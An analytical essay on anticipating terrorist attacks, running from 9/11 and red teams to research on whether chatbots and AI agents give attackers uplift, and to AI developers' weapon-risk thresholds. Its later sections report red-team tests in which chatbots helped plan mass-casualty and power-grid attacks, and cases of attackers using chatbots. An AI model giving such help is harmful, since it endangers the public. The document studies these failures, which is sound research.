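The 9/11 Commission called the possibility of such an attack "imaginable, and imagined", and the same chapter contains plenty of evidence that people had imagined it. In 1995 an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef told the Philippine police that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists flew a captured business jet towards Washington. Planners at NORAD considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from preparing for war in Korea.

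Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration came closest to anticipating the September 11 attacks. In August 1999 they listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might attempt, but judged it unlikely because they assumed he would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide attack wouldn't allow. Al-Qaeda's Mohammed Atef had reportedly rejected ordinary hijackings because the group didn't want to bargain.

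Several parts of the government had the idea, but none put it to use. Creativity researchers would call this a failure of innovation rather than creativity. "Failure of imagination" is a fair description only if imagination includes developing an idea. Clarke attributed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies, and he did not or could not get the government to fix the weaknesses.

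Clarke also gave a reason to doubt that one more warning would have helped. He testified that a report about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat warnings.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, went further in a 2004 review quoted in *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*. He called the account of how the attacks surprised America "a product of hindsight". He thought the commissioners had jumped from a few missed opportunities to a diagnosis of systemic failure, when the explanation might be bad luck, the enemy's skill or the almost infinite number of targets. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, sums up the book that followed as frankly pessimistic: governments can do only so much to prevent serious surprise attacks and have probably already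 reached that limit.

*U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of Posner's books, summarises his argument. Intelligence agencies never have enough information, because the enemy chooses the time, place and means of attack. The information they have may be scattered among offices that don't share it, and somebody still has to interpret it. People readily believe that an event will happen again, but find it hard to organise their thinking around one that has never happened. Members of a group also drift towards the same view. An analyst who goes along with a mistaken consensus shares the blame, while one who raises a false alarm takes all of it and will find it harder to be heard next time. Posner therefore wanted several agencies to compete over the same information, and opposed the Commission's plan to put one director over all of them.

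Posner's argument is strong against the belief that somebody should have predicted September 11, but weaker against using an imagined attack to check existing defences. The commissioners thought that any serious study of a suicide hijacking could have led officials to strengthen cockpit doors or prepare crews for a different kind of hijacker. Neither step required knowing the date or the target. Posner could reply that officials had thousands of possible attacks to study and no good reason beforehand to pick this one. That reply has some force, and it means that choosing which imagined attacks to study is at least as hard as imagining them.

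Falkenrath (2004), a former White House homeland security official, made a related complaint in his review, *The 9/11 Commission Report*. He praised the commission's history but argued that its discussion of the four failures didn't explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks. Even so, *Countering Terrorism With "Blue Sky" Thinking* (Robson Morrow, Kolbe and Mowatt-Larssen, 2022) again traces strategic surprise to failures of imagination. It reports on a December 2021 meeting in Jordan, where 129 experts from 29 countries discussed future terrorist threats, and recommends scenario planning and war games that cover unlikely but very harmful events.

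### Red teams

A red team is a group assigned to find weaknesses by thinking and acting as the adversary would. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, set up the CIA Red Cell within days of September 11 and told it to challenge what other analysts believed. Its short papers are deliberately speculative. In one, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, the Red Cell considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

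By 2004 the Department of Homeland Security was trying a different kind of red team, inviting outsiders to imagine attacks, among them the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, philosophers and computer programmers. Outsiders haven't learned which ideas the profession considers silly, and they have no career in the agency to protect. But novelists are used to inventing plots that hold a reader's attention, so they may imagine attacks that a terrorist group couldn't carry out or wouldn't try, since most groups prefer familiar methods.

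JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) discusses who should be on a red team. JASON is a group of scientists who advise the US government, and the Defense Department had asked them whether anyone could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks. They noted that red teams usually have six to ten members, who may differ from the terrorists they imitate in culture, religion and upbringing. An expert who briefed them argued that it matters even more to match the terrorists' "professional culture", meaning their skills, training, experience and contacts. By that standard, a team of engineers with no relevant experience might imitate Aum Shinrikyo well but the Provisional IRA poorly.

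Time is another difficulty for red teams. A terrorist group may plan for years and replace members as its needs change, as Al-Qaeda did when it found better pilots, whereas a red team typically meets for a short period with the same people. JASON also recommended repeating exercises. An analyst learns more when several independent teams choose the same target than when one team chooses it. If they all choose different targets, the spread is a rough measure of the uncertainty.

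Some red teams attack real defences instead of imagining plots, so their work is much easier to evaluate. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials could count those failures, change the procedures and test again, but nobody can count how many of the novelists' imagined attacks would have worked. But testers can only test defences that exist. Before 2001, even if screeners had caught every banned item in a test, crews would still have had the same expectations about what a hijacker wanted.

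### Structured methods and the office fridge

Analysts also use written procedures to make themselves consider more possibilities. Suppose lunches keep disappearing from an office fridge, and the manager wants to know how the next one might be taken.

In structured brainstorming, an analyst puts a question on the wall, such as "How could someone end up with a lunch that isn't theirs?" Her colleagues write their ideas on separate notes without talking, then stick them up. They sort the notes into groups, name each group and look closely at any notes that don't fit. They discuss which ideas are plausible only after that. The silence keeps the boss from speaking first and is meant to help the group produce more ideas. Experiments since the 1950s have repeatedly found that people who brainstorm aloud produce fewer ideas than the same number working alone, partly because only one person can talk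 at a time.

Morphological analysis is more systematic. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, and Tom Ritchey, a researcher at Sweden's defence research agency, later adapted it for computers. The manager breaks the problem into dimensions and lists the possible values of each:

| Who takes it | When | Why nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague from the same floor | Mid-morning | The kitchen is empty |
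| A colleague from another floor | Lunchtime | They eat it openly as their own |
| A visitor | Evening | They say they mixed up two boxes |

Taking one value from each column gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. She then rules out pairs of values that can't go together. Visitors have left by the evening, the kitchen is never empty at lunchtime, and a visitor has no lunch in the fridge to mix up with anyone else's. Excluding these three pairs removes eight combinations and leaves 19, some of which she probably hadn't considered.

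Checking pairs of values saves much work on bigger problems. Six dimensions with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but analysts have only 375 pairs to judge (15 pairs of dimensions, with 25 pairs of values in each). A computer can then list the combinations that contain no rejected pair. There may still be thousands, which is one reason the 2010 workshop on terrorist innovation doubted that anyone could write a general list of warning signs.

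The table is a tool for what Boden calls combinational creativity, and it can only combine what somebody has put into it. In all 19 combinations, the manager assumed that a person took the lunch to eat it. If that assumption is wrong, filling in the table more carefully won't help.

Boris Zlotin and Alla Zusman developed Anticipatory Failure Determination from TRIZ, a Soviet system for solving engineering problems. Analysts ask how they would make something fail, rather than how it might fail. They then ask what they would need and whether it is already there. A manager trying to find out why lunches keep vanishing from the office might ask, "How could I make sure that lunches vanish every week and nobody is to blame?" One good answer is to tell the cleaner to throw away any box without a name on it, and to provide no labels. If the office has had that rule since spring, it is probably the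 cause, and she can fix the problem by buying labels.

Asking how to break a system, instead of how to protect it, may help because people defend a system they run but enjoy breaking one. A related technique has some experimental support. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The additional reasons aren't necessarily better, though, and testing these methods is harder than teaching them.

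### Does it help to play the criminal?

*A 'Criminal Personas' Approach to Countering Criminal Creativity*, by Hilton and Irons, directly tested ordinary brainstorming against a form of role-play. Hilton and Irons started from Ekblom's observation that designers think about people who use a product as intended, while an offender sees it completely differently. They wrote five short character sketches based on research into why people offend. "Excitement", for instance, is a teenage joyrider who can shut out any fear of being hurt or jailed. "Consequences" is an anxious introvert in their early twenties who enjoys planning and setting puzzles.

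Hilton and Irons ran four two-hour sessions, two with product designers and two with computer forensics practitioners. The practitioners were academics and members of a police cyber-crime unit. In each profession, one group brainstormed normally and the other did so in character, after a few minutes to prepare. All the groups thought of ways to commit theft and vandalism, then proposed ways to prevent them. The designers worked on everyday objects and the practitioners on computer crime.

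The designers suggested covering a bum-bag in zips of different colours to stop a thief from quietly unzipping it. Only one zip opens, and the owner knows which. They also proposed a law requiring chewing gum to be non-stick.

These are the average numbers of ideas and solutions per person:

| | Ordinary brainstorming | In character |
|---|---|---|
| Designers, ideas for theft | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Designers, solutions to theft | 2.3 | 2.1 |
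| Designers, ideas for vandalism | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Designers, solutions to vandalism | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Practitioners, ideas for theft | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Practitioners, solutions to theft | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Practitioners, ideas for vandalism | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Practitioners, solutions to vandalism | 0 | 0.6 |

When people worked in character, the designers had more ideas but fewer solutions, and the practitioners had more solutions but only about half as many ideas. Four of the eight figures in the table rose and four fell, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that ideas and solutions both increased. In the body of the paper, Hilton and Irons correctly limit the benefit to ideas for the designers and solutions for the practitioners, and they call the result "only indicative".

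These results are weak evidence. Each condition had only one session, so one talkative participant could have produced any of the differences. The two professions also worked on different crimes, so either the profession or the crime could explain why their results differed. In every comparison, the group with more ideas had fewer solutions. Perhaps groups that put more effort into ideas had less left for solutions, in which case the role-play may have changed how people used their two hours rather than how inventive they were. Hilton and Irons also counted ideas without judging their quality, so a law against sticky gum counted as much as a better lock.

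The participants found the role-play useful, although the designers admitted they slipped in and out of character. A larger study could repeat each condition with many groups, give both professions the same crimes, and have security staff rate the solutions without knowing which method produced them.

### Dismissing what looks unfamiliar

The FAA analysts had already thought of a suicide hijacking in 1999, but they lacked a reason to take it seriously. Researchers at NCITE, the US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, are studying "novel threat bias", the tendency to dismiss threats because they are unfamiliar. One phase of a project described in NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* will produce a report on cases in which officials failed to properly assess new methods of attack, with lessons for threat assessors.

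The bias is plausible because threat assessment involves a great deal of uncertainty. In experiments published in 2012, Jennifer Mueller and colleagues found that people who felt uncertain tended to associate creative ideas with negative words, even if they said they valued creativity. But case studies of missed threats can't show how common the bias is, because they leave out the strange ideas that analysts dismissed correctly. If 999 of every 1,000 unfamiliar threats come to nothing, an analyst who dismisses all of them is nearly always right, but the case studies would cover only the exception. A fair test would compare how analysts treat familiar and unfamiliar threats that are equally likely, which is hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

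Training is another possible remedy. d'Amato and Hunter (2023), in *Creativity training needs assessment for homeland security enterprise*, searched databases of civilian and military jobs for tasks and skills that match the steps of the creative process. They concluded that homeland security staff need training in creative problem-solving and time for activities like red teaming, though the benefit will depend on the organisation, its leaders and how confident people are in their own creativity. Their study shows that the work calls for creative thinking, but it doesn't test whether trained analysts give better warnings. Posner would expect a trained dissenter to meet the same resistance from bosses as an untrained one.

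Not everyone who does this work thinks a lack of imagination is the main obstacle. In 2024, 30 practitioners, academics and private-sector specialists were interviewed about how to tell that a terrorist group is preparing to attack abroad. The group's own public statements were the most commonly mentioned sign of a change in its intentions, named by 21 of them. Most thought past failures had come from having too much information to sort properly, and seldom from having too little. One said that the most telling signs are usually the ones analysts are least likely to see. Another said that a military commander can check whether an enemy's submarines are in port, but nobody can confirm that no one is planning an attack today.

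Their answers support Posner more than the Commission, but only up to a point. Groups that publicly name their enemies seldom reveal how they plan to attack them. Bin Laden publicly declared war on the United States in 1996, but someone still had to work out how he might attack.

### Movie plots

Bruce Schneier calls very specific imagined attacks "movie-plot threats". He argued in 2005 that defending against them makes people safer only if the defenders guess the plot correctly. He would rather spend money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is. In 2006 he began an annual contest on his blog for the best movie-plot threat.

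If attackers are equally likely to choose any of 100 plots, a measure that completely blocks one plot removes at most 1% of the risk, and less if the attackers switch to another. Police work that uncovers one plot in ten, whatever the method of attack, removes 10%. Blocking a single plot is worth paying for only if it is very cheap or that plot is much more likely or more harmful than the rest.

Schneier's criticism is a good argument against buying a separate defence for each scenario. Imagining scenarios can still be useful, because analysts can compare many plots and look for something that many of them require, such as a trained pilot willing to die. The criticism applies mainly to officials who imagine plots but don't compare them in this way.

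Vivid plots are also too easy to believe. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone. Mentioning terrorism has a similar effect. In a 1993 study, people offered to pay more on average for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause.

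Each added detail makes a plot easier to picture and less likely to happen. If a plan has six steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan works about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). People who have spent an afternoon inventing those steps may well come away thinking the attack is almost inevitable.

The usual precaution is to have one team write the scenario and another, which has not spent a week on it, estimate how likely it is. Analysts can also use a scenario only to work out what would happen if the attack came, without claiming that it will. This is sensible but difficult, because a minister deciding how to spend a budget will want a probability.

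Novel threat bias leads people to underrate unfamiliar attacks, while vivid stories lead them to overrate the attacks described. Officials gave suicide hijackings too little weight before 2001, and many people overrated the chance of another after the September 11 attacks. Teaching analysts to be more open to strange threats could therefore make their estimates worse, unless they also learn that a vivid story does not make an attack more likely.

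### What nobody can check

The JASON scientists had a more basic objection. They found no credible approach that could accurately anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. They argued that a model of an event that has never happened can't be tested against the event, and that officials shouldn't rely on a model nobody can test. Some people had told them the danger was too urgent for normal scientific standards, but they called this advice misguided. They compared the problem to curing cancer or predicting earthquakes, where progress comes in small steps that others can check.

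They also complained that hardly anyone was measuring false alarms. Suppose, for example, that ten of the ten million people who pass through a country's airports in a month are plotting an attack, and that a remarkably good screening system catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about ten plotters and 10,000 innocent people, so only one alarm in a thousand will be real. Officers who have searched several hundred harmless travellers in a row will not treat the next one as an emergency.

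Analysts who use games to practise warning often avoid this problem by accident. JASON reviewed a planned exercise in which officials from several agencies would spend two hours a day for a month searching ordinary data for hidden clues about attacks. The scientists liked its realism but pointed out that the clues came far too often. In a realistic game, the correct answer on most days would be that nothing is about to happen. Such a game would be dull, but it would show how many false alarms a team raises for each attack it detects, the figure that advocates of more imagination need most.

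Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can change their behaviour in response to attempts to predict it. The planned exercise left this out because it had no active red team, and JASON considered red teams practically the only way to study how attackers react to defences. JASON also used game theory to examine these reactions. If defenders and attackers agree on how much each target is worth, the defenders will protect the most valuable ones until an attacker has no reason to prefer one over another. The defenders have then spent their money well, but they can't predict where the attack will come. They can predict something only if the attackers value targets differently from the way they do. A red team that can work out what a group cares about may therefore be more useful than one that invents ingenious methods. The FAA analysts, for example, identified the right method but misjudged the motive.

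Defenders of scenario work can accept most of this. JASON itself recommended using red teams, while admitting that their best size, composition and duration were open questions. Defenders can say that they are preparing for attacks rather than predicting them, much as an architect in San Francisco designs for an earthquake without knowing when it will come. But the architect knows roughly how strong and how frequent earthquakes are in that area, and someone preparing for an attack that has never happened has no such record. Until an attack comes, they can't tell whether their preparations match the danger or are far out of proportion to it.

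### Giving attackers ideas

Publishing an imagined attack may also help someone commit it. When the economist Steven Levitt asked readers of his *New York Times* blog in 2007 how they would attack if they were terrorists, many were furious. He replied that terrorists had probably thought of such attacks already, and that the people trying to stop them could use the suggestions.

The best evidence that public warnings can give attackers ideas comes from Al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo that journalists found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. American officials and experts trying to anticipate attacks had issued such warnings for much of the 1990s, and these seem to have given Al-Qaeda the idea.

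But the warnings gave Al-Qaeda an ambition without the skill to achieve it. Carrying out an attack is usually harder than thinking of one, so a general scenario in a newspaper probably does little harm. More detailed information is more dangerous, since a tester's report that identifies a weak point could save an attacker months of work.

Secrecy can also leave weaknesses unfixed, because the people who could fix them often work outside the government. In 2005 the US government asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish a mathematical study of a vulnerability in the food supply. The Academy delayed the paper, consulted officials and then published it, arguing that the information was already public and that defenders needed the analysis. A common compromise is to publish the kind of threat and the remedy, but give the details only to the people responsible for the target. This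 works less well when thousands of companies own the targets, because details shared with that many people will probably leak.

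## What AI adds to people's harmful ideas

Plotters have to work in secret, so they get little information or honest criticism. Reis had nobody to point out the flaws in his banknote scheme, and a terrorist can't safely consult an expert. A chatbot offers some of the missing information and criticism, so psychologists who study malevolent creativity have begun to ask how much difference it makes.

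d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Harm*, argue that AI can help people to generate, select and carry out ideas that are new and harmful. They go through the stages of the creative process, from defining a problem to planning how to act on a solution. They treat AI as a partner, and it is the person who wants to do harm.

AI is likely to help more at some stages of developing a harmful idea than at others. A chatbot might help someone turn a vague grievance into a definite goal, or it might discourage them from acting. It probably helps most with gathering information, because it can summarise in seconds what would take days to read. It can then list possible ideas, comment on them and break the chosen one into steps. It may even provide the approval that some people want before they act. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas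 Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot he called his girlfriend. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) say in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that the case has worried many analysts.

### A prank against a rival team

Much of the experimental work comes from NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska. For *AI Made Me Do It?*, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues recruited 180 people online and told them about a social threat from a fictional opposing team. Participants had five minutes to gather information before describing a prank against the team. Sixty-four could question a chatbot modelled on ChatGPT, 47 typed questions to an avatar that answered aloud, and 69 had only a digital notebook.

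The notebook group's ideas were more harmful than those of either AI group, although the researchers had expected AI to make the pranks more original, better and more harmful. Using AI to gather information was associated with more original ideas, as expected, and worked better than asking it for ideas. But people who used the chatbot to evaluate their ideas came up with more harmful ones. Participants apparently decided for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked it for an evaluation may have had harsher pranks in mind from the start.

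Theobald and colleagues conclude that publicly available AI prevented harmful ideas. The most likely reason is that the chatbot had safeguards and steered people towards milder pranks. If so, the experiment measured the effect of the safeguards more than the effect of AI. People who spent their five minutes typing questions may also have had less time to think of something nasty.

The task was very mild, since even the most harmful prank may have been no worse than humiliating, and nobody had to carry it out. The groups were also uneven in size. If each person had an equal chance of joining each group, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in nine, so it could easily be luck. But if people gave up on the avatar because it was slow or strange, those who stayed may have been unusually patient. The researchers report significant differences between the groups but not how large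 they were.

### Safeguards and expectations

In a later set of studies, *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, Hunter and Elson (2025) studied AI tools with and without ethical constraints. They found that the constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas, and concluded that AI's effect on novelty and harm depends on how tightly its guidelines limit it. Their finding supports the simplest explanation of the prank experiment.

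The chatbots people actually use may not have the same effect. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (CBS News, 2026) reports that three in five of the AI models examined by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism failed its safety test. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help with attack planning from four widely used chatbots. Safeguards that make a prank milder in a five-minute experiment may also fail to stop someone who keeps asking for weeks.

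The group has since moved on to AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision. In September 2025 NCITE predicted that access to such systems would lead people to more harmful and more novel ideas when they identified strongly with a group and felt justified. The first results instead concern how people respond to these systems. In *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2026), people handed over harmful planning tasks to an autonomous system that sometimes went against or beyond their intentions. Their willingness to act on its output depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected, while their trust in it depended more on attitudes they already held.

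This is rare evidence about the later stages of a harmful idea. An unpredictable AI agent may deter a cautious plotter, much as 17 November's members worried that an unfamiliar weapon would malfunction. More reliable agents would remove that deterrent. But wanting, during an experiment, to act on a plan is very different from carrying it out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these experiments measured whether AI makes people more able to carry out an idea. Researchers call that increase in ability "uplift" and define it relative to other available help, because anyone with a chatbot also has a search engine.

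Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used harmless stand-ins, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

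The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success rate | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference of one person is not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, and those who had predicted a large benefit were wrong about both groups.

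There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached 21 of them than in the other group.

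The participants' opinions help explain the result. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Video can show how careful manual work is done, which is close to the "hands-on feel" that Danzig thought Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Novices also had trouble recognising when the AI was wrong. An expert might have noticed the mistakes and got more from the same models.

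The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline figures suggest. Because there were so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. It also can't show what later models would do. Participants used models from mid-2025, including two released during the trial, and newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back. People are also getting more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

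The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials in secret, and used models without the safety filters that companies normally add. Even so, few succeeded, so the models of the time clearly didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

AI may help more with harmful acts that need little physical skill. In *Examining the Malign Use of AI*, Elson, Hunter and colleagues (2025) concluded from case studies that AI had "sharply lowered barriers" to propaganda, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and making weapons. The first two are plausible because they depend mostly on convincing messages. The claim about weapons is harder to reconcile with the laboratory trial, at least for weapons that take practice to make.

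### Better ideas that resemble one another

Experiments on ordinary creative tasks have found that AI can improve each person's idea while making different people's ideas more alike. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from an AI model first. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most. But those stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones.

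In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found a similar loss of variety. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. Nine people who worked separately with ChatGPT all named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

The loss may depend on the tool. SciTechDaily's *New Research Challenges the Myth That AI Stifles Human Creativity* describes a Swansea University experiment in which more than 800 people designed virtual cars with an AI system that encouraged them to explore. The researchers concluded that AI can support creativity by engaging and inspiring people, but this doesn't show whether the designs were more varied.

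These studies involved stories, toys and cars, so applying their findings to attackers is an inference. If many would-be attackers consulted the same few systems, their plans might be better than those they would make alone but easier to anticipate. Suppose 100 attackers working alone would split evenly among 20 methods. Completely blocking one method would stop five of them. If AI advice led half of them to the same method, blocking that method would stop 50. Defenders could also ask the same systems the same questions to see which ideas recur.

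Defenders have two reasons not to rely on attackers choosing similar plans. The most popular method might be one they can't block everywhere, such as driving into a crowd, and attackers whose first choice was blocked could ask the AI for another. A single attacker also needs only one plan that works, and has no reason to care whether other people's plans are similar.

The similarity also makes the prank experiment harder to interpret. A prank can seem original to someone who reads it alone, even if the chatbot gives everybody the same one. In Boden's terms, it would be new to the participant but not historically new.

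### What attackers have used AI for

Terrorists and other attackers have used chatbots. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reported a sharp rise in such use that year. According to ASIS International, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at his school after using a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan.

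Organised groups have also used AI, though the evidence is more limited. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with Al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025.

In some cases AI played a small part or there was hardly a plot. Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* describes a boy who had just turned 14 when he began researching targets in 2024. He asked ChatGPT about security at possible sites but found bomb-making instructions elsewhere. The judge said he had no concrete plans or materials. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old supporter of Islamic State. They found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his chat logs, but no imminent plot.

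A list of cases in which plotters used chatbots can't show uplift. Suppose half of all teenagers use chatbots regularly. About half of teenage plotters would then have chat logs even if the chatbots made no difference to their plots, and the number of cases would rise as chatbots became more popular. To measure uplift, researchers would need to know what the same people would have done with a search engine instead.

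Chatbots can also expose the people who use them. Hungarian police arrested a 16-year-old in September 2026 after an American AI company told the FBI about his messages to its chatbot, according to 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026). But chat messages help only if someone acts on them. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that OpenAI failed to act appropriately on the flagged chats of the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The family of a wounded child is suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker.

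### Was any method new?

Glazzard and colleagues find little evidence that prompting a chatbot leads to previously undiscovered methods of attack. Bombings, stabbings and shootings were all familiar long before chatbots. They think analysts often overstate the risk, since terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. When terrorists have adopted new technology quickly, they have usually used it to communicate. The security scholar David Wells had similarly found, in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025), that groups mostly used AI to improve what they already did.

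Broekaert and Clarke also think predictions of chaos go beyond the evidence, but they are less reassuring. They studied Islamic State, whose supporters began experimenting with AI around 2023, mainly for propaganda and translation. In June 2025, a magazine published by the group's Afghan branch called using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's advice was shallow and partly AI-written. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI has so far extended earlier practices. They add that the small number of known plots reflects how little outsiders can see.

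They also describe groups that use a new technology badly at first, then improve through practice until it suddenly becomes effective. Islamic State's use of drones shows the risk of judging too early. The analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross has admitted that he and others dismissed the danger because they imagined terrorists trying to copy large American drones, whereas the group adapted small ones.

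Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. ASIS International's summary notes that most involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods. These totals don't isolate the effect of AI, which might have made some attackers more capable while other causes reduced the number of attacks.

Terrorism research uses a looser standard than newness to the world, and by that standard almost any method is an innovation for a teenager acting alone. Horowitz found that groups copying suicide terrorism needed links to others who already used it. Islamic State's "virtual planners", who coached attackers online, provided such links at a distance, and Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over more of that work. If they are right, AI will first affect terrorist innovation by making imitation easier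 for people who have nobody to teach them.

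## Attack plans produced by AI systems

If AI systems mostly make imitation easier, they will spread known methods to more people. The companies that build the most capable systems prepare for this, but they treat it as a separate and more serious problem in their safety policies if a system could help produce a new kind of threat. The novelty of the threat therefore affects which protections a model needs, and sometimes whether a company may keep developing it.

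### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, rates each danger it tracks as High or Critical. This table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

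| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to produce and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a novel weapon of that kind would require |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a regulated or new biological one without human involvement |
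| OpenAI, cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended systems | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or devises and carries out novel strategies from a general goal |

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, but Anthropic defines it by expertise. A model reaches the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The resulting weapon must also be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model could therefore reach CB-2 by doing a specialist's work without producing any idea the specialist would find new, while producing such an idea wouldn't be enough if the team still needed the specialist to make it work. Defining the threshold by expertise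 makes practical sense because experts can judge how much of their own work a model can do, whereas nobody can safely test a new weapon.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 and describes the new wording as a clarification. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The following month, Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Those two statements are easier to reconcile under the new wording, because a model can help a team without being able to replace its specialist.

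Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about later models. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it said the same of Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and its card for Claude Opus 5.5 also put that model between the two thresholds.

### What OpenAI counts as new

OpenAI classifies dangerous AI capabilities partly by whether they create new kinds of threat. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

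A looser kind of novelty applies at both levels. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. An old weapon would count if the person making it could never have made one before, much as terrorism research counts a copied method as innovation.

Because OpenAI measures uplift against 2021, before any of these models existed, a new model could reach High even if it helps novices no more than its competitors do. For CB-2, Anthropic compares a new model with the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates prevent each company from excusing its own model on the grounds that everyone else's is just as dangerous.

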